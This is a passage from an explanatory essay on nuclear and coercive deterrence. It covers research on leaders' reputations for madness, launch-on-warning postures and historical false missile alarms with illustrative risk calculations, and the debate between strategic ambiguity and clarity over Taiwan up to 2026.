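McManus (2021), in *Crazy like a Fox?*, ran the first large statistical test of the theory. She used news reports to code how strong each leader's reputation for madness was, so she was measuring how others saw the leaders, not their mental health. She then tested how this reputation related to general deterrence, which means keeping other states from starting a dispute at all, and to success in bargaining once a crisis had begun.

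Leaders with a reputation for madness did worse at general deterrence. In crises the reputation sometimes hurt them too, though it may have helped under certain conditions. Her analysis suggests that the harm comes from a commitment problem, as in the third row of the table. Journalists may be quicker to call a leader mad when his country is already in conflict, so part of the link could come from failed deterrence causing the reputation.

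In her 2019 article, McManus argues that whether seeming mad helps a leader depends on the kind of madness. She distinguishes four types, with an example of each, based on whether others think the leader weighs consequences and whether he seems mad about one issue or everything.

| | Mad about some issues | Mad about everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Weighs consequences but has extreme preferences** | Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 | Saddam Hussein |
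| **Does not weigh consequences** | Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

She expects a leader in the top left cell to do best, as long as the dispute is over the issue he cares about. His threat on that issue is believable, and his opponent can expect him to stop once he has what he wants.

In 1938 other governments thought Hitler was fanatical about uniting Germans in one state, and Britain and France let him take the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. When he occupied Prague in March 1939, that aim could no longer explain his actions, and Britain promised to defend Poland. McManus warns that other factors affected all four cases, so they make her theory plausible but do not prove it.

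Other research is more favorable to madman theory. McManus cites psychological experiments in which people who showed anger or changeable emotions won more concessions in negotiations. But the other party in these experiments did not have to fear being attacked after agreeing.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) uses five survey experiments to test whether seeming mad helps a leader. Schwartz finds that it gives a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home, which may erode those advantages. He considers this clearer support for madman theory than most earlier studies had found.

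Nixon's experience fits the finding that seeming mad can hurt a leader at home, since it is hard to convince foreigners that he is mad without alarming his own voters. He dropped the offensive that would have made his warning to Hanoi believable, partly because he feared American protesters, and he kept the alert secret from the public.

A reputation for madness also wears off. McManus says in the interview that Vladimir Putin gained one by invading Ukraine in 2022, but that it faded somewhat when the war went badly and he still did not use nuclear weapons. A leader who wants to keep the reputation may have to do something reckless now and then, and suffer the consequences.

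### Trump's unpredictability

During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump said that the United States had to be more unpredictable. McManus thinks he has cultivated the image of a madman more than most leaders, and she calls Kim Jong Un of North Korea the closest comparison.

Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017. In 2019 he noted that people had called his approach crazy and claimed that it had brought North Korea to the negotiating table. He was the first sitting American president to meet a North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, but The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* points out that the confrontation ended without progress on North Korea's nuclear weapons.

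Supporters also note that Russia launched no invasion while Trump was president, an observation by the columnist Janan Ganesh that Fair Observer treats as suggestive but not conclusive. Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. If it attacks a neighbour at random about three times in 20 years, the chance that a given four-year term passes without an attack is about 55 per cent, so the lack of an invasion in Trump's first term is weak evidence that seeming mad deterred Russia.

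Iran has been a harder test. The war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States later blockaded Iranian ports, and Trump threatened to destroy power plants, bridges and "a whole civilisation". In April he announced a two-week ceasefire while Iran remained defiant.

An article republished by RSN argues that after the bombing campaign nobody in Iran's security establishment doubted Trump's willingness to use force, but that Iran lacked a credible assurance about what would happen if it complied. Basis Point Insight's *Who the Madman Theory Is Really For* emphasises that Trump had let five deadlines pass, and argues that talk of a madman strategy was aimed at American voters before the November elections.

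Both arguments could be right. Iran's leaders had seen Trump both attack and back down, and could not easily tell which of their own actions would lead to which response. In the earlier table's terms, *p* may have been high, but *q* was high as well.

In late August, Zeitzoff (2026) could still joke in *It's a Mad World* about whether the Strait of Hormuz, which Trump had been trying to make Iran reopen, was open. Trump had also belittled Canada, called for annexing it and made extraordinary demands in trade talks. Zeitzoff described how Canada walked out of the talks and imposed its own tariffs, despite the likely damage to its economy. If the Canadian government expected each concession to bring further demands, it had little reason to make the first one.

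Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues in *They Have Trump's Number* (2026) that America's adversaries have adjusted to Trump faster than its allies have. He says China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have each learned to handle Trump through some mix of defiance, flattery and imposing costs he did not expect. Most allies have deferred to Trump in the hope that the pressure would stop, but Daalder says it hasn't. Daalder is a critic of Trump, and his argument is a judgement rather than a count of cases.

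## What does readiness to launch on warning cost in false alarms?

Readiness to launch on warning, before the attacking warheads land, makes a threat of retaliation easier to believe. The leader does not have to seem mad, because if he waits he may lose the missiles he would retaliate with. But he has only minutes to find out whether the warning is true.

### From detection to order

American satellites watch for the heat of rocket exhaust, and radars can confirm an attack once the missiles rise above the horizon. The public record of what happens next is fullest for 1979 and 1980, when the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, assessed the signals. It shared its assessments with Strategic Air Command and two Pentagon command centres. The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig describes the procedure in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and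 the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Officers at the four centres discussed suspicious signals in telephone conferences at three levels:

- They held 1,500 to 2,000 Missile Display Conferences a year and judged fewer than 100 of the events to be a possible threat to North America.
- A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers and set emergency command aircraft moving.
- A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president. Nobody had called one by 1980.

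A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of such an attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), while the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15. Officers need much of that time to assess the report and reach the president, and more to send out his order. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, calculates that he would have two or three minutes at best to weigh his options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who put it at less than ten. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos and cannot recall after launch, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after his decision.

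The warning systems of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' notice of a submarine launch off the North American coast. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The report was false, but Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

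### Why planners wanted it

By the late 1960s American officials feared that a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, would eventually carry several accurate warheads and could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. Strategic Air Command also worried about a "pindown" attack, in which submarine-launched missiles would explode above the silos to stop the Minutemen from taking off. Launching on warning would leave the attacker hitting empty silos. An attack on command posts might also prevent anyone from ordering retaliation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system addressed that fear while letting leaders wait instead of launching on warning.

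Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials were divided over launching on warning. Robert McNamara reportedly said that the United States would never do so while he was defence secretary, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, thought in 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make a Soviet attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Under Carter, the American war plan gained an option called launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as launch on warning.

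Odom objected in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to show that the silos were under attack. He added that the American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos", because the Soviet missiles would already have left them.

Submarines weaken the case for keeping the option to launch on warning. They let the United States retaliate even if it loses every silo, and a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack on its own territory. The option adds much to deterrence only if the attacker thinks it can find the submarines or cut them off from their commanders.

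### An option with a deadline

American officials insist that launch on warning is an option, not a policy. Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 stated that the United States would not "rely on" it in an "irrevocable manner", but also called for leaving Soviet planners uncertain. In a study Congress requested, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information. By that description he has not tied his hands, because he has made no pledge that would embarrass him if he waited and no machine will launch for him.

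The vulnerable silos still constrain the president, because he could lose the missiles in them if he waits for proof of an attack. Preparing to move quickly sets a deadline for the decision but does not determine it, as with the German plan for Liège in 1914. A critic in Carter's government accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but argued that policy should not force him to.

The posture also leaves something to chance in Schelling's sense, because neither an attacker nor the president's own advisers can be sure that the president would wait. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the 1970 arms talks, saw some deterrent value in Soviet uncertainty about this, but thought that a mistaken Soviet view of American policy would do more harm than good.

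Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option to launch on warning because it complicates an enemy's planning. They accept that deciding in minutes makes miscalculation more likely, and they mainly propose to address this with better-prepared advisers, earlier warning, and forces and communications that can survive an attack. If the forces could survive, a president would lose less by waiting.

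### Four false alarms

| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | A simulated attack entered NORAD's live display | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Numbers that changed between 2 and 2,020 | A faulty computer chip at NORAD | The sensors showed nothing, and command centres had different numbers |
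| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from high clouds, in the usual explanation | Stanislav Petrov doubted the satellites, and radars showed nothing |
| 25 January 1995 | A rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile | A Norwegian and American research rocket | Russian radar operators saw that it was not heading for Russia |

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) relays the account of the 1979 alarm that Brown gave Carter. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up none. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken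 off without him.

Brown assured Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Many accounts of this alarm include a story from Robert Gates, later director of the CIA. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and he was a minute from calling Carter when Odom reported that other systems showed no launches. But PBS puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the story fits the night of 3 June 1980 better.

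The trouble that night began at about 2.25 a.m. A NORAD computer constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally a row of zeros, so that they could tell the line was working. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Later the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

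NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. NORAD judged the warning false at 2.40, but nine minutes later the Pentagon duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which led the Pacific Command to send up its airborne command post. Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 2.58. Engineers then restored the computer's configuration to reproduce the fault. When the false numbers returned on 6 June, bomber crews started their engines again.

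Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but he remained sure that the United States would not take any offensive action based on false information.

In 1983 the error came from the sensors. The Soviet Union had put its satellite system, Oko, into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov, the officer in charge of its command centre that night, doubted the new satellites and thought the United States would not begin a war with only five missiles. The computer passed such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov called his superiors to tell them that this one was false, although the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that he decided not to report the warning.

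Petrov did not have the power to launch anything, and several higher command posts would have assessed the alarm. The Soviet Union also may not have been ready to launch on warning at that time. Its forces had long planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and they were only beginning to prepare to launch while under attack. Even if Soviet leaders had believed the satellite warning, they might have waited for explosions before retaliating. Petrov made the right decision, but it may not have been the only thing that prevented a war.

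The 1995 rocket was on a mission to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the flight in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews. In the usual account, the alarm led President Boris Yeltsin to activate his nuclear briefcase, the device through which he would authorise a launch. Historians disagree about how seriously he took the alarm. Unlike the other three alarms, this one came from a real rocket, so a second sensor could not have shown that nothing was there, and the operators needed to work out where the rocket was going.

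### Did the checks work?

Brown answered in 1979 that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The people and the independent sensor links had worked as intended, and the president never had to make a decision. The later alarms support his claim to the same extent, since officers identified each one as false before anyone fired a weapon.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less confident about such systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and that have little slack to stop one failure from leading to another. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The message of zeros, for example, was meant to check the circuits but gave the faulty chip something to corrupt. Launch on warning also removes slack, because waiting is the simplest way to find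 out whether a warning is real.

Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*, where he compared it with the more hopeful view that organisations become highly reliable through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. He thought defence officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrongly loaded tape instead of the way they had designed the system. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but officials refused for lack of funds. In March 1980 NORAD's commander reported "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, but a different part failed less than three months later.

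Bruce Blair, the former missile officer who wrote about Perimeter, objected to the launch-under-attack option itself. He thought adding it to the war plans weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

Podvig concludes from the June 1980 false alarms that keeping people in the loop guarantees little. The officers could see that the satellites and radars showed nothing, but still gave great weight to a screen of changing numbers because their checklists assumed that an attack could come at any minute. He finds no good reason for the Threat Assessment Conference on 3 June or for Strategic Air Command's 13-minute delay in ending its second alert.

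Strategic Air Command's defenders can reply that starting bombers' engines is reversible and protects the planes from destruction on the ground, but the other side may notice the precaution. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with one of their own. A Pentagon official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

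The strongest reason to expect leaders to hesitate is that an attack without a preceding crisis is very unlikely. Suppose serious false alarms occur twice a year and the chance of a real attack in a calm year is one in 1,000. About one warning in 2,000 would be real. But in a crisis with a 1 per cent chance of attack in a given week, about one warning in five would be real, so leaders would have far more reason to believe the same warning.

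A second, independent set of sensors helps a great deal. If it wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 100, a confirmed warning would be about 96 per cent likely to be real in that crisis, but only about 5 per cent likely in the calm year. These figures assume that the two sets fail independently, but in 1979 and 1980 faults in the computers that combined or transmitted the data made several kinds of false missile appear together. Officers caught the errors because they could also see the sensors' data directly.

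None of the four alarms happened during a direct military confrontation like the 1962 Cuban crisis, although relations were very tense in 1983. Their good outcomes are therefore weak evidence about how leaders would behave if they already expected an attack. The mishaps Sagan found during the 1962 alert show that faults can also happen in a crisis.

### Putting a number on the risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled how a false alarm could lead to war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of what has to go wrong for a disaster to happen, and treated alarms and crises as random events with a certain average frequency. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) assumes that warning systems and launch procedures have been essentially the same since about 1975. There is little public information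 on how often officers have held the higher-level conferences, and none on how often leaders launch when they wrongly believe an attack is coming, because it has never happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two serious false alarms a year, one in 20 reaches the president as a probable attack, and he launches in one of every 100 such cases. The risk of accidental war is then 2 × 1/20 × 1/100, or 0.1 per cent a year. If he would launch in one in five such cases during a severe crisis, a month-long crisis would carry a risk of about 0.17 per cent, which is more than the risk in a whole calm year.

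A yearly 0.1 per cent risk of war adds up to a risk of almost 5 per cent over 50 years, because the chance of avoiding war for all 50 years is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95.1 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

We cannot tell from history which row is right. Fifty years without an accidental war would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the average yearly risk was below about 6 per cent. The calculation assumes the same risk every year, but the real risk would probably be concentrated in a few crises.

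The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), where the model was developed, reports that the modelled risk fell when countries kept their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts or lowered their forces' alert level for part of the time. Its researchers would not recommend either measure without studying its effect on the risk of deliberate war. The doomsday machine's break-even rate involved the same trade-off between deterring real attacks and avoiding responses to false alarms.

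American and Russian generals quoted by Common Dreams (2015) called launch on warning a Cold War relic "whose risk today far exceeds its value." They argued that both countries could safely give it up because both have forces that can survive a first strike. If both lowered their alert levels, the generals argued, neither would need to race to raise them in a crisis, because each could still retaliate after an attack.

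### American, Russian and Chinese postures in 2026

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that having so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks", and Barack Obama wanted launch under attack to play a smaller part in planning. Neither changed the posture as president. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes US forces as always ready to launch promptly if the president authorises a response to an incoming attack. The PolicyRisk website lists 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles in 2026, across about 450 launch sites.

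Russia describes its posture more openly. The National Security Archive judged that Vladimir Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 strongly suggested Russia would strike back on warning. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. The November 2024 version adds a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones towards Russia, which gives its officers more kinds of warning that they could misread.

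China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first and traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it planned to retaliate slowly. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces describe a move towards launch on warning, with hundreds of new silos, early-warning satellites and more missiles kept ready. The change could make China's retaliation more certain, but it would also expose China to the kind of false alarm that the United States and the Soviet Union experienced when their warning systems were new.

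New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It never restricted alert levels, so its expiry did not by itself make either country quicker to fire. But it had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and an attacker that aimed two at each of 450 American launch sites would have used 900 of them. Without that limit, an attacker can put more warheads on its missiles, strike the silos, and still have plenty left for other targets. This makes silos more vulnerable and gives their owner a stronger reason to launch early.

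New START's inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so by the time the treaty expired, the United States and Russia had lost much of the information it provided. A separate 1988 agreement, under which they notify each other of ballistic missile launches, did not depend on New START.

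## Is a clear commitment safer than a vague one? The United States and Taiwan

American officials want an attacker to be unsure whether they would launch on warning. For decades, presidents have also mostly declined to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan at all, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Critics of the policy think a clear promise to defend the island would make war less likely.

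### From a treaty to a law

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war, but it kept Quemoy and other small islands a few miles from the mainland. Mao Zedong's forces began shelling Quemoy in 1954, and that year the United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang. The treaty committed the United States to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement" (quoted in Benson, *Constructing International Security*). Dulles called this vagueness about Quemoy "deterrence by uncertainty". In January 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised Eisenhower to defend Taiwan and the Pescadores and let him decide whether that required defending the smaller islands too.

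Eisenhower's officials worried about Chiang as well as Mao. Chiang wanted to return to the mainland, and a firm promise to defend Quemoy might have tempted him to start a fight there and draw the United States into it. Chiang's and Mao's forces were already skirmishing around the islands, so Washington would have struggled to tell who was to blame. Schelling criticised the vagueness over Quemoy as a loophole, but he considered only how it looked to Mao.

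Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended the defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979 to govern the remaining relationship with Taiwan. Under the act the United States provides Taiwan with defensive weapons and treats an attack on it as a matter of grave concern, but does not promise to fight. In a joint statement with Beijing in 1982, Ronald Reagan's government said that it intended to reduce the arms sales gradually. The United States has therefore been clearer about supplying Taiwan with weapons than about whether it would fight for it, though Beijing also objects to the arms sales.

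### Deterring two governments at once

Defenders of ambiguity say it deters both Beijing and Taipei, an effect they call dual deterrence. Chinese leaders have reason not to attack if they think the United States might intervene, and Taiwanese leaders who think it might not have reason not to declare independence, which China regards as grounds for war. Kuo (2023) writes in *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* that supporters also credit the policy with keeping the United States from being dragged into a war it does not want.

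Benson calls the danger of a firm promise moral hazard, the insurance term for people taking more risks when someone else will bear the losses. He argues that Schelling and Fearon saw little use for half-commitments because their theories left out the ally's behaviour. Of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks, he counts 74 that promised help unconditionally, 139 that promised it only if an outsider started the war, and 46 that were ambiguous.

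Suppose, using invented numbers, that under a vague policy the yearly chance of an unprovoked Chinese attack is 2 per cent and the yearly chance of a war over a Taiwanese declaration of independence is 0.4 per cent. The United States would join either war half the time. Suppose also that a firm pledge cuts the chance of an unprovoked attack to 0.5 per cent, but that the United States then joins 95 per cent of any wars.

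| | Unprovoked attack | War over independence | Any war | War between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague policy | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Firm pledge that emboldens Taiwan | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Firm pledge that does not embolden Taiwan | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If the pledge emboldens Taiwan, there are slightly fewer wars, but nearly all of them are between the United States and China, both nuclear powers. On these figures, the pledge makes a war between the two less likely only if it raises the risk of war over independence by less than about 0.4 percentage points.

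Whether a clear pledge lowers the risk of war depends as much on China's strength as on Taiwan's caution. Suppose the yearly risk of an unprovoked attack under the vague policy were 0.2 per cent, as it might be if China's forces could not cross the strait. The yearly risk of a war between the United States and China would then be 0.3 per cent. A pledge that prevented every unprovoked attack and did not embolden Taiwan would still raise that risk to 0.38 per cent, because the United States would almost certainly join any war over Taiwanese independence.

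A conditional pledge might avoid this by promising help only if Taiwan had not provoked the attack. But everyone has to believe the condition, and provocation is hard to define in advance. A formal declaration of independence would clearly count, but a new constitution or a referendum on joining the United Nations might not. China could also claim provocation whatever Taiwan did.

### The argument for clarity

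Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and David Sacks, a researcher there, made the best-known case for a clear commitment in *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). They accepted that ambiguity had helped restrain both China and Taiwan for forty years, but thought it had "run its course" because China was now stronger and more assertive. They wanted Washington to state explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan, while keeping its one-China policy, under which it recognises only the government in Beijing.

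Sacks expanded on this in the Jackson School of International Studies' *David Sacks Interview* (February 2026). He said China held back for decades mainly because it could not have taken the island, so deterrence worked "almost by default". He fears that once Xi Jinping believes he has a workable military option, Xi will convince himself that the United States would stay out. Sacks therefore wants "deterrence through certainty".

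Sacks answers the worry about moral hazard by distinguishing two kinds of war. A pledge would prevent a war of choice, in which China attacks because it thinks it can win with few losses. If Taiwan declared independence, China would see a war of necessity and fight regardless of American promises or the state of its own army. Sacks argues that Taiwanese voters know this, so a promise of American help would not make them reckless. He and Haass also insist that the pledge would not be "a blank check", because they expect Taiwan to keep to the status quo.

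Polling gives him some support. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* reports a survey in which only 16 per cent of Taiwanese thought the island should move toward independence even at the risk of war with China, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. But the Taiwanese respondents answered while American help was uncertain, and the argument is about what would happen if it were certain.

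Clarity would also constrain later presidents. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs. Clarity* argues that an explicit policy would make it politically damaging to weaken the commitment, and would give American allies in the Pacific a stronger reason to prepare for a war over Taiwan. Advocates of ambiguity see this constraint as a drawback because it could draw a president into what Reiter calls the wrong war.

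### The argument for staying vague

Some defenders of ambiguity think uncertainty is enough to deter China, because Chinese planners who do not know how the United States would respond may assume the worst. Others warn that clarity could make China more suspicious of American aims. Taipei Times (2021) quotes Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, as saying that Beijing would find a shift to clarity "deeply destabilizing" and would take it as proof that Washington was determined to hold China back, by force if necessary.

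In *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, Weiss, Glaser and Christensen support arming Taiwan but think Beijing also needs assurances. In *Balancing Assurances and Threats in the Case of Taiwan*, a German Marshall Fund podcast about the article, they stress that a threat has to be conditional as well as credible. A Chinese leader who expected Taiwan to become permanently independent even if he held back would have less to lose by attacking.

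Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, agree that deterrence needs assurances but deny that the two sides are in a security dilemma, in which each arms only because it fears the other. The disagreement is about what Xi wants. If he mainly wants to prevent independence, reassuring him makes war less likely, but if he wants to control Taiwan regardless of what Taiwan does, only the losses he would suffer by attacking will stop him.

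Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* argues that Washington should openly adopt a policy of not intervening, because Taiwan is not a vital American interest and a war over it could turn nuclear. A less drastic proposal, in Brookings' *Should the United States change its policies toward Taiwan?*, is to stay vague about war but make it certain that an attack would permanently damage China's economic relationship with the United States. That threat is easier to believe than a threat to fight, though carrying it out would be expensive for American businesses.

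### Missile tests in 1995 and 1996

China began firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan in the summer of 1995, after the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university there. When Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, an assistant defence secretary, what the United States would do in a war, he replied that nobody knew, because "it's going to depend on the circumstances". Small Wars Journal traces the informal concept of strategic ambiguity to Nye's remarks in this period. China fired more missiles in March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, which Lee won. The United States responded to the missiles by sending two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

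Nye's answer did not prevent the second round of missiles, which supports the case for clarity. But ambiguity is supposed to prevent a Chinese attack and a declaration of independence by Taiwan, and neither happened. The absence of an attack is weak evidence for ambiguity, because China could not have invaded successfully at the time. Washington seems to have decided that vagueness alone was not enough. Wang (2013) describes how it turned afterwards to a more active form of dual deterrence, warning and reassuring each side.

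Benson's models show that ambiguity can be a sensible choice, but they cannot show that it kept the peace in the Taiwan Strait. He acknowledges that peace there may have had nothing to do with the American commitment. He also notes that many historians blame Britain's vague commitments in July 1914 for leading both sides to misjudge what Britain would do.

### Asking the Taiwanese

Johnston, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity*, tested part of the argument with survey experiments on random samples of Taiwanese. In November 2019 they asked respondents to imagine that China had attacked. Six versions of the scenario differed in whether Taiwan had declared independence and whether the United States stayed neutral, hesitated or came to its defence. People were more willing to fight when American help was certain, but less so if Taiwan had declared independence first.

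A second survey, in November 2020, asked how likely people were to support independence. When American help went from uncertain to certain, the share who were at least somewhat likely to support it rose from about 39 to about 47 per cent.

Both sides can therefore cite these results, since a pledge might make Taiwan both harder to conquer and keener on independence. The second effect is less worrying because respondents were imagining that China had already used force, and people who would back independence during an attack might still oppose a declaration that could provoke one. Johnston and colleagues conclude that deterrence would be strongest if Washington were credibly committed both to defending Taiwan and to preventing its formal independence. They assume that China would rather deter independence than force unification, the point Sacks is least confident about.

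### Biden's four statements

Joe Biden said four times as president that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said afterwards that policy had not changed. China protested, but as ChinaTalk points out, Xi Jinping did not respond with a blockade or an invasion. Taiwan did not declare independence either. China's largest military exercises of those years followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, in August 2022. This suggests that Beijing may object more to signs of official recognition than to talk of military help, though her visit was also planned and public, whereas Biden was answering interviewers' questions.

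The denials make this an imperfect test, because Biden neither signed a treaty nor asked Congress for a law. His statements may still have had an effect in Taiwan. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *The Risks of Ambiguity* reports that the public there paid more attention to the president's assurances than to the corrections.

### Trump, Xi and an unsold arms package

Donald Trump has gone back to not saying whether the United States would defend Taiwan. After a meeting with Xi, which RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) dates to 2025, he said that only he knew the answer.

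His government approved about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan that December. A further $14 billion package, which includes air defence missiles and would be the largest ever, has waited months for approval. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that at the Beijing summit in May Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan would put relations "in great jeopardy". It also reports that in September China was believed to have threatened to call off a second summit if Washington approved the package. Trump did not approve it, and Xi came to the summit. The package had already stalled, so it is unclear whether the threat changed anything.

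At that Washington summit, Trump played down the package as one of many such sales, and Xi pressed him to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026). Opposing independence would go further than American policy, which is that the United States "does not support" it. The two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* relays the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Trump repeated the usual wording and Xi urged him to do the "right thing" on Taiwan. The White House had not published its own account when the Chinese one appeared. Fakti later reported that the $14 billion package was still awaiting approval, and quoted an American analyst, Zack Cooper, who expected no announcement for at least a month.

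FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) calls the result an "unstrategic ambiguity". Dual deterrence needs the chance of American help to depend on who starts the trouble, so that Beijing and Taipei both have a reason for restraint. If it depends instead on whether China buys enough soybeans, which is roughly the bargain Sacks fears, neither gains by holding back. The delay also weakens the supply of weapons, the part of American policy that used to be fairly clear.

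### Japan speaks more plainly

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a crisis over Taiwan "could constitute" a situation threatening Japan's survival, in which Japanese law allows the country to fight alongside an ally. Earlier prime ministers had avoided saying this in public. Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026) reports that China then demanded a retraction, warned its citizens against visiting Japan and restricted imports of Japanese seafood. In January China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japanese military users, and customs data for June showed no shipments to Japan of gallium or of three rare earths.

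Takaichi explained in January that Japan would not automatically fight if China and the United States clashed, but she did not retract the remark. In Shenzhen she said there had been "absolutely no change" in Japan's position since 1972, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s position on Taiwan has not changed, PM Takaichi says*. Xi shook her hand but held no formal meeting with her.

Beijing punished Takaichi's remark, which contained the word "could", far more heavily than Biden's flat promises. Japan may have been an easier target, or Beijing may have wanted to stop the remark from becoming settled policy. Advocates of ambiguity can cite the episode as evidence that speaking plainly provokes retaliation. Advocates of clarity can answer that it shows Chinese leaders take foreign intervention seriously, and that Takaichi's refusal to retract under pressure probably made her words more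 believable.

### What would favour each side

Continued peace would favour neither side, since both predict it under their own policy. Other observations would be more useful.

| Would favour clarity | Would favour ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Chinese records in which leaders plan an attack because they expect the United States to stay out | Chinese records in which leaders plan an attack because they expect American backing for independence |
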